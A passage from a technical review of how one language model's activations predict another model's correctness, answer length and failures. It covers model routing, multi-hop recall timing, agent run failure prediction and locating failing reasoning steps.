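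Despite the better ranking, the models that SharedTrunkNet chose answered 32.9% of these questions correctly, the same share as the models chosen by one of the text-based routers. When training included Humanity's Last Exam, SharedTrunkNet reached 44.3%.

A milder change between training and test questions reduced accuracy much less. SharedTrunkNet was trained on science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then chose models for humanities and social science questions. Accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.9% after training on all subjects.

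### Why another model's activations can work as well

In the mixed pool, a target's own activations usually weren't the best predictor of its failures, though they should be if difficulty is specific to each model. The table gives the AUC for the six targets whose own activations the team could read.

| Target | Its own activations | gpt-oss-20b as reader | Qwen 3.5 122B as reader |
|---|---|---|---|
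| gpt-oss-20b | 0.826 | (own) | 0.886 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.862 |
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.832 | 0.883 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.823 | 0.877 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.890 | 0.845 | 0.892 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.886 | 0.840 | (own) |

Predictions from a small reader can be as good as predictions from the larger target's own activations, as with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Qwen 3.5 35B comes close for the 122B version, with an AUC of 0.883 against 0.886. But a smaller model from the same family isn't always a good reader. Nemotron Nano 30B reaches only 0.749 for Nemotron Super 120B, compared with 0.856 from Super's own activations.

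The conflict with Lugoloobi and colleagues is smaller than it seems because they compared which problems are hard for each model with which are hard for human students, not for other models. The same problems could be hard for two models even if different ones are hard for people, and an activation from either model could then predict the failures of both.

Many questions also don't distinguish between models. In the mixed pool, all nine models answered the same 52.5% of questions correctly and all nine failed on another 12.8%, so any measure of general difficulty does well on nearly two thirds of the data. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) also found little benefit from using a model's own activations on full test sets. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations were only slightly better than probes on text embeddings, and in two of three models they were comparable to probes on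 another model's activations. On mathematics, all three kinds of probe did equally well.

A reader can even help to predict failures that are specific to the target. The features h come from the reader, but the predictor learns separate weights for each target k from that target's results. For a linear probe, this gives

p_k = σ(w_k · h + b_k)

Suppose h is (1, 0) for a geometry question and (0, 1) for a law question. One target is bad at geometry, and the weights learned for it are (−2, 2). Another is bad at law, and its weights are (2, −2). With no offset, the predicted probability of a correct answer to the geometry question is 0.12 for the first target and 0.88 for the second. The reader only has to represent the question's subject, and doesn't need to share the targets' weaknesses or contain any information about them.

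This can't be the whole explanation, because a text embedding also represents the subject, and the best readers do clearly better. The NVIDIA team's explanation concerns the geometry of the reader's activations. They suggest that good readers have activations that vary in many directions, don't all point the same way, and separate correct from incorrect answers well. They measure the first property as effective dimensionality,

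d_eff = (Σ σ_i)² / Σ σ_i²

where σ_i is the variance along the i-th principal component. With variances of (4, 4, 4, 4), d_eff is 4. With (13, 1, 1, 1), it is about 1.5, although the total variance is the same. A reader with a higher d_eff spreads its information over more directions. The second property is the average cosine between pairs of activations, and the third is Fisher separability.

The team acknowledges that this evidence is correlational, since they didn't change a reader's geometry to see whether its predictions improved. Fisher separability also explains little on its own, because it measures how far apart the target's correct and incorrect cases are, which is nearly what the AUC measures. The other two properties don't depend on the target's results, so they could explain more, but the layers where they peak don't consistently match those where the classes are easiest to separate.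 A simpler possibility is that the Qwen readers represent the questions in more detail than the others.

A test on questions where two models disagree would help settle the matter. The team reports that the models disagree on 61.5% of frontier questions. This counts every question where at least one of the 11 models differs from the rest, so any two of them probably agree much more often.

When the outcome being predicted is not correctness, a probe on the larger model's own activations can do much better than a probe on a small model's. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) predicts which mode of response a 70-billion-parameter model will adopt. A probe on that model's activations reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.866, while a probe on Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.72 at the deepest layer tested. The paper attributes the small model's score to the ambiguity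 of the prompts, since prompts that lead to one of the modes tend to be more ambiguous. It also notes that the large model's advantage may come partly from processing the prompts in more detail.

That experiment also suggests, roughly, that a target's own early layers might add little. The 70B model's probe scored 0.63 at the first layer and 0.74 at layer 20, about a quarter of the way through, then levelled off between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36. The first quarter of the 70B model was therefore only slightly more informative than the 1B model, and took far more computation.

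### Little to gain from stopping early

The missing experiment would use the first third of a small model's layers to predict whether a much larger model answers correctly. Tests of models predicting their own correctness suggest that these early layers would predict less well than the small model's middle layers. They might still do well on familiar questions, but text embeddings already predict almost as well as activations there, so a text embedding would be the natural choice.

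Stopping early also saves much less money here than in a safety filter. On the frontier pool, using Qwen 3.5 35B as the reader costs about $0.0002 per question, while the chosen target costs $0.027. The reader accounts for 0.76% of the total cost, so running only the first quarter of its layers would reduce the total by about 0.6%. Choosing a model takes up 0.79% of the average wait. An early layer would have to predict almost as well as a later one to justify such a small saving, except where the target's answers are so short that the reader makes up a large part of the cost.

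## Predicting how long a larger model's answer will be

A router has to estimate what each model's answer would cost before the model writes it. The router in *LLM Router* bases this estimate on each model's median answer length, which is a poor guide for reasoning models because they write out their working first. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, an answer at the 90th percentile of length is 11 to 121 times as long as one at the 10th, depending on the model. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal instead predict a length for each question from the activations of a small model that processes the question but generates no text.

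### From activations to a price

The reader is Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers and keeps its original weights. Milios and Pal take activations from eight of these layers, apply mean and last-token pooling to each, and join the 16 vectors into one vector h. They don't specify which eight layers they use, and they don't compare layers at different depths. Their results therefore show how well a small model's activations predict the length of a larger model's answers, but not whether early layers alone would be enough.

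For each target model, a linear probe predicts the logarithm of the answer's length:

ln(predicted length) = w · h + b

The probe is a ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) trained on a few hundred questions per dataset. It predicts the logarithm of the answer's length, so predicting 500 tokens for a 1,000-token answer counts as the same size of error as predicting 5,000 for a 10,000-token answer.

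Converting a predicted logarithm back into tokens tends to underestimate the average length. To correct this, Milios and Pal multiply the converted prediction by the average of e^(residual) over the training questions, where the residual is the actual logarithm minus the predicted one. If half the residuals are 0.5 and half are −0.5, the factor is (1.65 + 0.61) / 2 = 1.13, and a prediction of 1,000 tokens becomes 1,130.

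Separate linear probes on the same activations predict whether each target will answer correctly. The router then chooses the model with the highest

score = V · p − c

Here p is the predicted probability of a correct answer, c is the predicted cost, and V is the value of a correct answer. V sets the balance between accuracy and cost, as λ does in *LLM Router*.

Suppose V is 5 cents, a weak model costs 0.1 cents per 1,000 tokens, and a strong one costs 0.4 cents. On each of two questions, the weak model has a 60% chance of being right and the strong one has a 90% chance, so the questions differ only in the predicted lengths of their answers.

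| | Weak model, tokens | Weak model, score | Strong model, tokens | Strong model, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 500 | 3.00 − 0.05 = 2.95 | 1,000 | 4.50 − 0.40 = 4.10 |
| Second question | 2,000 | 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80 | 10,000 | 4.50 − 4.00 = 0.50 |

The router sends the first question to the strong model and the second to the weak one. If the predictions are right, this costs 0.6 cents and gives 1.5 correct answers on average. With median lengths, the two questions would have identical scores, so a router could average 1.5 correct answers only by choosing at random which question goes to the strong model. That would cost 0.6 cents half the time and 4.05 cents the other half, an average of about 2.3 cents. Milios and Pal also compare routers by the cost of reaching the same accuracy, averaged over 12 accuracy levels.

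### Savings on nine datasets

The five targets are OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at low and medium reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b at medium and high effort, and DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash. The table gives the savings that Milios and Pal report relative to median-length pricing, first for a router that knows each answer's actual length and then for one that uses the predicted lengths. R² is the share of the variation in log length that a probe explains on test questions, so 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

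| Dataset | Subject | Saving with actual lengths (%) | Saving with predicted lengths (%) | R² across the five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 40.1 | 27.8 | 0.71–0.75 |
| APPS | Programming | 34.4 | 16.8 | 0.54–0.68 |
| CodeContests | Programming | 35.8 | 9.4 | 0.35–0.52 |
| BigCodeBench | Programming | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.45–0.71 |
| Omni-MATH | Mathematics | 51.9 | 31.5 | 0.66–0.73 |
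| AIME | Mathematics | 29.2 | 14.9 | 0.41–0.51 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 58.0 | 23.4 | 0.26–0.62 |
| SuperGPQA | Knowledge | 60.6 | 33.0 | 0.22–0.75 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Mixed reasoning | 38.1 | 23.5 | 0.56–0.90 |

Using predicted lengths saves 9% to 33% on eight of the nine datasets. The estimates are uncertain, especially for CodeContests (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 19.8%) and APPS (4.2% to 30.4%). The two lowest R² values, 0.26 on MMLU-Pro and 0.22 on SuperGPQA, are for deepseek-v4-flash. SuperGPQA still has the largest saving, perhaps because there is so much to save that even rough predictions help.

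The savings also depend on which models the router can choose from. Without gpt-oss-20b at low effort, which is cheap and solves many of the problems, the saving on LiveCodeBench fell from 27.8% to 6.5%. With five models that don't write out long reasoning, the saving was 12.1% on LiveCodeBench, 6.8% on Omni-MATH and 0.8% on MMLU-Pro. Some of the variation in the length of these models' answers comes from malfunctions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, repeated itself until it reached the output limit on 9% to 12% of mathematics problems, and this is hard to predict from the text of a problem.

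A length predictor could succeed by recognising which benchmark a question comes from, as a correctness predictor can. Differences between benchmarks account for 24% to 40% of the variation in each target's log length. To test how much their length probe depends on recognising the benchmark, Milios and Pal mixed questions from all nine datasets and gave one router the true benchmark of each question, so it could use each model's median length on that benchmark. A router with the probe but without the benchmark labels still spent 22.4% less.

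The router's savings were less consistent when Milios and Pal trained the length and success probes only on datasets other than the one being tested. The router still saved 26.0% on LiveCodeBench and 26.6% on MMLU-Pro, but on a smaller set of Omni-MATH problems the saving fell from 17.8% to 4.0%, and on BIG-Bench Extra Hard the router spent 3.4% more than with median pricing.

### Why a separate model can predict length

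A model can give answers of different lengths to the same question, and that part of the variation cannot be predicted from the question. Milios and Pal estimated its size from repeated answers. For example, if a model's log lengths are 6.9 and 7.1 on one question and 8.9 and 9.1 on another, the averages are 7 and 9. These averages have a variance of 1, while the answers to each question have a variance of 0.01 around their average. The share of the variance that lies between questions is therefore 1 / 1.01, or 0.99. For the real targets, this share was between 0.71 and 0.99 on every dataset with repeated answers.

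The targets also tend to give long answers to the same questions. A linear formula using the actual lengths of the other four targets' answers explained 42% to 96% of the variation in a target's log length, with one exception on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. A reader can therefore help predict answer length without access to the target, as long as its activations represent what makes most models answer a question at length.

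But the shared part is not enough for choosing between models. Milios and Pal tested a version that predicts one length per question and adjusts it by a fixed factor for each target. For some targets, its predictions were nearly as accurate as those of separate probes, but the router with separate probes spent 10.7% less on LiveCodeBench and 21.1% less on Omni-MATH. If the predicted length for one model is always three times that for another, the router can't identify the questions on which the first model would write only slightly more.

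Difficulty partly explains how long an answer is. The rate at which the other targets solved a problem explained about half of the variation in log length on LiveCodeBench, AIME and CodeContests, but less than a fifth on MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA, BIG-Bench Extra Hard and BigCodeBench. Estimating length from the predicted chances of success therefore worked nearly as well as a separate length probe on most of the mathematics and programming datasets. On the knowledge questions in MMLU-Pro, where difficulty explained much less of the variation, the separate probe reduced spending by a further 18.4%.

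It is unclear how much a separate predictor loses by not seeing the target model's activations. *OUTLETS* (2026) describes this as a possible limit on accuracy. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a predictor using the target's own activations had a 55% lower average error than a BERT model trained to predict length from the prompt. But a retrained BERT is probably a weak substitute for the activations of a modern language model. In one of Milios and Pal's comparisons on Omni-MATH, a linear probe on an unchanged Qwen3 0.6B saved 31.9%, while a copy of the same model fully retrained to predict length saved 20.0%.

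### Where the activations add little

No length predictor could help much on BigCodeBench. Its tasks require short functions with similar solutions, so even a router given the actual lengths would save only about 10%, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

The failure on CodeContests is more informative because 92% to 96% of the variation in length lies between problems, and the targets largely agree on which problems need long answers. Yet Milios and Pal's probes explain only 35% to 52% of the variation. Part of what they miss is difficulty, since adding the other models' solve rates to the prediction raised R² by up to 0.21, compared with at most 0.07 on LiveCodeBench. A similar gap appears for deepseek-v4-flash on MMLU-Pro, where 92% of the variation lies between questions and the other targets' lengths explain 62%, but the probe explains only 26%.

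On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the activation probe predicts length well, but predictors that used a small text-embedding model saved about as much (24.4%). The dataset has 23 tasks, each with fixed instructions and its own answer format, so a predictor can estimate length largely by recognising the task.

Text embeddings did worse on most of the other datasets, even when the embedding model was as large as the reader. Milios and Pal trained the same kind of ridge regression on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-4B and left their success predictions unchanged. With activation-based lengths, the router spent 16.9% less than with embedding-based lengths on LiveCodeBench, 15.8% less on both Omni-MATH and MMLU-Pro, and 9.7% less on AIME. On the remaining five datasets, it spent 1.2% to 7.0% less.

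This control makes it unlikely that the reader's size alone explains the activations' advantage. It doesn't isolate the source of the advantage, because an embedding model normally provides one vector per text, while the reader provides 16 from eight layers. A baseline using 44 surface features of the prompt, such as its length and number of examples, did worse than the embedding on every dataset except BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

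### How large the reader needs to be

Milios and Pal repeated the experiment with Qwen3 readers of five sizes. The table gives the saving (in %) relative to median-length pricing.

| Reader | LiveCodeBench | Omni-MATH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.1 | 27.9 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 27.6 | 29.0 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, original release | 25.5 | 28.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 30.7 | 20.7 |
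| Qwen3 14B | 28.8 | 27.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, later release (main reader) | 27.8 | 31.5 | 23.4 |

The saving does not grow with reader size from 1.7B to 14B. The 0.6B reader saves somewhat less on LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, but as much as the 14B reader on Omni-MATH. The savings from the two releases of the 4B model differ by 2.3 to 3.4 points, so the choice of release matters about as much as size. Small readers from three other families save 25.1% to 28.2% on Omni-MATH and 16.9% to 21.4% on MMLU-Pro.

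A larger reader also costs more to run, about seven times as much per forward pass for the 14B model as for the 0.6B model. When Milios and Pal included each reader's cost, the router with the main 4B reader cost 7.3% less than the one with the 14B reader on LiveCodeBench and 10.5% less on MMLU-Pro.

The savings in the table depend only weakly on the quality of the predictions. On MMLU-Pro, the average R² rose from 0.33 with the 0.6B reader to 0.44 with the original 4B reader, while the saving rose by only 3.6 points. Each saving is also measured against a router that uses the same reader's success predictions, so the savings exclude any gain from a larger reader predicting correctness better.

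Larger readers were better at predicting correctness in *LLM Router*, where the larger model of each family had an average AUC 0.007 to 0.046 higher on the frontier pool. An improvement this small may change few of the router's choices and save little money. The result doesn't contradict the results for length, because the two studies are hard to compare. The smallest reader in *LLM Router*, with 20 billion parameters, was larger than the largest one Milios and Pal used. The NVIDIA team also trained its router on about 8,200 questions for the frontier pool, while Milios and Pal used a few hundred per dataset, which may be too few to benefit from the extra detail in a larger model's activations.

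### Length predictors tested layer by layer

Experiments in which models predict the length of their own answers show more clearly how much the early layers contribute. Xie and colleagues compared five layers of the 24-layer Qwen 2.5 0.5B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table gives two measures of the prediction error, in tokens.

| Layer | Relative depth | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
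|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 85.9 | 110.2 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 81.3 | 97.5 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 70.3 | 93.5 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 70.8 | 94.3 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 73.9 | 93.0 |

Most of the improvement in mean absolute error comes between layers 8 and 12. But about three quarters of the drop in root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, comes by layer 8. Predictions from an early layer may therefore avoid some of the worst mistakes without being very accurate on typical answers. The comparison has no baseline that ignores the activations, so it doesn't show how much layer 1 contributes.

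Reading layer 8 with this method wouldn't save much computation, however. Xie and colleagues pool the prompt's tokens by giving more weight to those after which the model is uncertain about the next token:

weight of token i = e^(H_i) / Σ e^(H_j)

H_i is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain. Three tokens with entropies of 0, 1 and 2 would have weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The model has to run to its final layer to produce these probabilities, so a truncated model would need another way to pool the tokens.

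*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) includes the baselines that this comparison lacks. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on the prompt's length and words reduced the error to 50.5, and a linear probe on the last prompt token's activations from all layers reduced it to 42.3. The regression therefore achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the median using only surface features. Merzouk and colleagues also generated ten answers to each question, and the variation in their lengths suggests that even an ideal prediction from the prompt would be wrong by 30 to 35 tokens on average.

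They compared layers on a related task, in which a probe predicts at each point in an answer how many tokens remain. In Qwen3 4B, the probe's error was high in the early layers, fell mainly in the middle third and levelled off in the upper third. A probe that read all the layers together did better than one on any single layer, which supports Milios and Pal's decision to combine several.

*LARFT* (2026) reports a sharper change in Qwen 2.5 7B, using prompts that request a certain answer length. At the first generated token, a probe could barely read the final length from the shallow layers, but could read it at around layer 10 of 28 (a relative depth of 0.36). The prompt already contains the requested length, but it probably takes several layers of attention to carry that information to the new token. At the last generated token, the probe could read the length from layer 2, but the answer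 was complete by then, so the probe only had to detect how much the model had written.

Stopping the reader early could save a larger share of the cost here than in the correctness router, because the targets are much cheaper. Milios and Pal estimate that running the whole 4B reader would use up 2% to 10% of the router's saving on four datasets, and about 30% on APPS and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which have long prompts. Running only the first quarter of the layers would reduce that 30% to about 8%, but the results by layer suggest it would also make the length predictions less accurate.

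## Outcomes that are settled only during the computation

A small model's activations help predict the length and correctness of a larger model's answers partly because some questions are hard for most models or draw long answers from them. But the prompt doesn't always settle the outcome. A model may have to work out an intermediate fact before reaching the answer, and a model that samples its output at random can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

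### Two-step questions

To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" without writing out any steps, a model has to retrieve from its weights that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers at which each name becomes readable. They built 82,020 such prompts and tested six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

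For each model, they removed questions it could answer by a shortcut, such as those where "The spouse of Imagine is" already produces "Yoko Ono". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately.

They read the activations with Patchscopes, which uses the model's own text generation instead of a trained probe. They copied one token's activation into a second prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, and let the model continue. If the continuation named John Lennon, they counted his identity as readable at that layer.

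The averages for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, suggest that Lennon would first become readable from the token "Imagine" at about layer 9. Information about him would start to reach the last token, "is", at about layer 10, and Yoko Ono would become readable from that token at about layer 13 or 14. The table gives the average first layer for each model, counting only questions on which the decoding worked.

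| Model (layers) | Intermediate entity, correct answers | Intermediate entity, wrong answers | Final answer, correct answers | Final answer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
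| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

On correctly answered questions, the intermediate entity appears at a relative depth of 0.14 to 0.34 and the final answer at 0.38 to 0.51. A probe on the first third of the network would therefore often be too early to detect the answer. This may also partly explain why early layers did so poorly on StrategyQA, whose questions have unstated steps.

Biran and colleagues suggest that many errors occur because the first step finishes too late. If Lennon appears only at layer 12, the remaining layers may no longer hold the fact about his spouse. The timings modestly support this, since the intermediate entity appeared later on wrong answers in four of the six models but slightly earlier in the other two.

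Their stronger evidence comes from "back-patching", which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the model from there, so the model can use the earlier layers a second time. At least one pair of layers produced the correct answer on 32% to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, depending on the model and token. However, recognising the successful pair requires knowing the answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some of the successes may be luck.

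Detecting the intermediate entity would not help much in predicting whether the model will answer correctly. In Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes detected it on 46% of both the correctly answered questions and the others. And if a separate reader model's weights don't contain the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine", his name won't become readable at any layer.

This order can reverse when a question requires a longer chain of facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps. On two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the first intermediate entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. On four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that shallow layers recall plausible answers from the whole context and that deeper attention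 layers select among them.

An early answer could also be a lucky guess. A long question may end by asking for a country or a language, so a few common answers would often be right. Liu and colleagues filtered out some spurious matches and still found the reversal on four-step questions in Llama 3 8B. But they selected questions by whether the model answered the whole question and its parts correctly, which doesn't remove the ones it can guess.

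Llama 3 8B often failed multi-step questions even when it could answer each step separately. It got 59% of these two-step questions right, and 41% of both the three-step and the four-step ones. When it failed, the later facts in the chain were less readable in shallow layers. An early-layer probe might therefore predict some failures, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Analogies between stories

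Two stories can make the same point with different characters, settings and words, so recognising the analogy requires more than matching vocabulary. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters represent such analogies. They used 872 short stories that crowdworkers wrote to illustrate proverbs. Given one story, a small probe ranked other stories by how analogous they were to it. Two stories counted as a true match if they illustrated the same proverb.

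They scored the rankings by mean average precision (MAP). If the two true matches rank first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, and the average is 0.75. MAP is the mean of these averages over all the starting stories.

The best probe reached a MAP of 0.35. Probes on single layers scored between 0.33 and 0.35 throughout the network, so reading a deeper layer would not have helped. Prompting the 1B and 8B models to rate 20 candidate stories also gave a MAP of 0.35, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.82.

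McGovern and colleagues conclude that the Llama models encode narrative analogy weakly, but the models may barely encode it at all. When prompted, the 1B model rated a true match above a false one in only 49% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. A MAP of 0.35 could therefore be close to the score of a random ordering. The comparison is rough because the probes may have ranked different sets of candidates. Still, larger models can infer the analogy from text in which these small models show little sign of it in any layer.

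The results are very different for rhetorical parallelism, where the task is to find phrases with matching structure in 80 Latin sermons by Augustine. One example pairs "strength might be weakened" with "health might be wounded". Probes had a MAP of 0.73 to 0.75 in layers 0 to 2 and peaked at 0.93 to 0.94 in layers 8 and 9. The 1B model scored only 0.18 when prompted. McGovern and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the model encodes knowledge it can't use when prompted.

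A simpler explanation may be that the high scores in early layers mainly reflect position, since parallel phrases tend to be close together. A baseline that used only the distance between phrases had a MAP of 0.98, and adding the activations didn't improve it. In the prompting experiment, the candidates came in random order to remove this cue, so the probes and the prompted models didn't have the same information.

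### Hard tasks and bad runs

An AI agent works on a task over many turns, taking an action and reading the result each time. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's activations early in a run predict that the run will fail. Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had each attempted the same 500 software-engineering tasks ten times. The researchers took activations from layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 at the last token the agent had written by the end of turns 1, 3, 5 and 10. They trained linear probes on these activations and tested the probes on new tasks.

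Most evaluations of failure predictors combine runs of many tasks into one AUROC, so a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks, just as a correctness predictor can by recognising the benchmark. For example, an agent solved one task from Django, a framework for building websites, in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gave every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9 would have an AUROC of 0.9 across the twenty attempts, without using any information about the individual runs.

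The ten failed runs and ten successful runs form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run is from the hard task and the successful one is from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. It ranks one pair incorrectly. The other 18 pairs contain two runs of the same task, which have equal scores, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although the scores don't separate successful runs from failed ones within either task, where the AUROC is 0.50.

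In general, if w is the share of pairs that come from the same task,

pooled AUROC = w · within-task AUROC + (1 − w) · cross-task AUROC

In the Django example, w is 0.18. In the Laguna-XS.2 data it is 0.00068, so a predictor that improved from random to perfect ranking within tasks would raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.0003.

On average, the activation probes had a within-task AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. For Laguna-XS.2, the pooled AUROC was 0.107 higher. In the pooled comparison, three simple measures of elapsed run length predicted failure better than the best activation probe at every checkpoint, but their within-task AUROC was only 0.502 to 0.503.

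The probes did identify which software repository a task came from, with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that they would have detected a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more in their Laguna-XS.2 data, so a weaker signal could still exist.

On a larger collection of 80,036 runs by three Llama models, they compared a predictor based only on each task's failure rate with predictors that used the agent's visible behaviour. In multi-model data like these, "within-task" means the same task and the same model.

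| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the task, nothing from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Runs become easier to tell apart as they progress. When the researchers used the same runs throughout, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so short runs dropping out may explain part of the rise in the table but not all of it. Failures were also easier to detect in weaker agents. Among 17 models in another collection, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

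This may partly explain the much better results in *Doomed from the Start* (2026), where probes on the activations of small agents predicted failure early. After the first round of TextCraft, a crafting game, the AUCs were 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.81 for Qwen3 1.7B. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the AUC for Qwen3 1.7B rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third. These figures seem to combine different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could account for some of the probes' success.

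The same problem affects predictions about written reasoning. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a probe that others had used to predict from the first few tokens whether a mathematical solution would be correct. At the fourth token, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 but only 0.496 between attempts at the same problem. Bulut later trained a probe specifically to separate such attempts and found a small signal, mostly on three problems that the model rarely failed.

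A probe that reads only the prompt gives every attempt at a task the same score, so it can't predict which attempts will succeed. A router can still use such a probe, because routing only requires predicting which questions are hard for which model. The two agents' success rates also had a correlation of 0.863 across the 500 tasks, so largely the same tasks were hard for both.

Knowing which tasks are hard also saved more computation than the early warnings did. With a fixed number of tokens, choosing tasks by another model's success rates and the tasks' average token use solved up to 3.5 times as many tasks as giving every task equal turns. Stopping runs that seemed likely to fail did not improve on this. In simulations on Laguna-XS.2's runs, stopping runs early helped only with a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

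### Finding the step where reasoning fails

It can be hard to find where a model went wrong, even from its finished solution. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions that Qwen3 4B and 8B gave to hard mathematics problems. They divided each solution into steps, restarted the model from many of these steps, and measured how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

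If V_t is the success rate from step t, the best rate still ahead in the solution is

V*_t = the largest V_t′ at any step t′ ≥ t

Suppose the success rates at five successive steps are 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0 and 0. V* is then 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0. Subhnil and colleagues treat a solution as unrecoverable once V* is at or below 0.1, so this one becomes unrecoverable at the fourth step. In a "capability gap", V* is that low from the start. In a "near miss", V* never falls that low, but the final answer is wrong.

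They trained a probe on layers 23 and 24, about two thirds of the way through the network, to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 to 0.78 of a classifier that used features of the written text. For the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions that failed at a single step, and 47% of the near misses, as at least 50% likely to be correct.

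A separate probe was trained to locate the failing step from the whole solution. For the 4B model, its prediction was within two steps of the failing step in 46.3% of cases. A rule that always chose the same fraction of the solution's length was that close in 46.9% of cases, and the probe did worse than this rule in all ten training runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training set-ups, so the activations probably contain some information beyond length. The labels may be too noisy to show more, because they come from only 4 to 16 continuations per step.

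### Absent, unreadable or undetermined

A probe can fail because the layer lacks the information, because the probe can't extract it, or because the input doesn't determine the outcome. Each case needs a different remedy.

If the information is absent, meaning that no modest probe can extract it, a deeper layer or a reader with better knowledge may help. The definition specifies a modest probe because a powerful enough decoder could in principle find "Yoko Ono" from the first layer's activations by storing the missing facts and repeating the model's computation.

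When the information is present but hard to read, a better probe is needed. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to identify the intermediate entity in early layers where projecting the activation directly onto the vocabulary failed. A linear probe might also fail there, or it might succeed with enough labelled examples.

On the 8B model, Subhnil and colleagues' correctness probe tended to rate single-step failures above near misses, with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained differently on the same layers tended to rank them the other way, with an AUROC of 0.40. The correctness probe's scores therefore leave out some of the information about the type of failure in those layers' activations.

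If the input doesn't determine the outcome, no reader can reliably predict it, even from a deep layer of a large model. Subhnil and colleagues prove a version of this for V*. Suppose the same partial solution can continue in two equally likely ways, one with a V* of 0.6 and the other with a V* of 0. No function of the partial solution can return both values, so the best estimate on average is 0.3. They did not measure how often this happens, and this uncertainty can't explain why the probe that read whole solutions failed.

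Repeated attempts can show how much of an outcome is still undecided. Bulut examined 148 points in partly written solutions where one to three of four continuations had succeeded. After four more continuations from each point, 55 of the points had between three and five successes out of eight. Selecting points with mixed results makes this more likely, but 58% of the points also had mixed results in the second four continuations alone. For outcomes like these, a probe can at best predict the probability of success. If the target always chooses its most likely token and nothing outside it varies, the same prompt gives the same answer, and any remaining errors in predicting that answer come from the reader or the probe.
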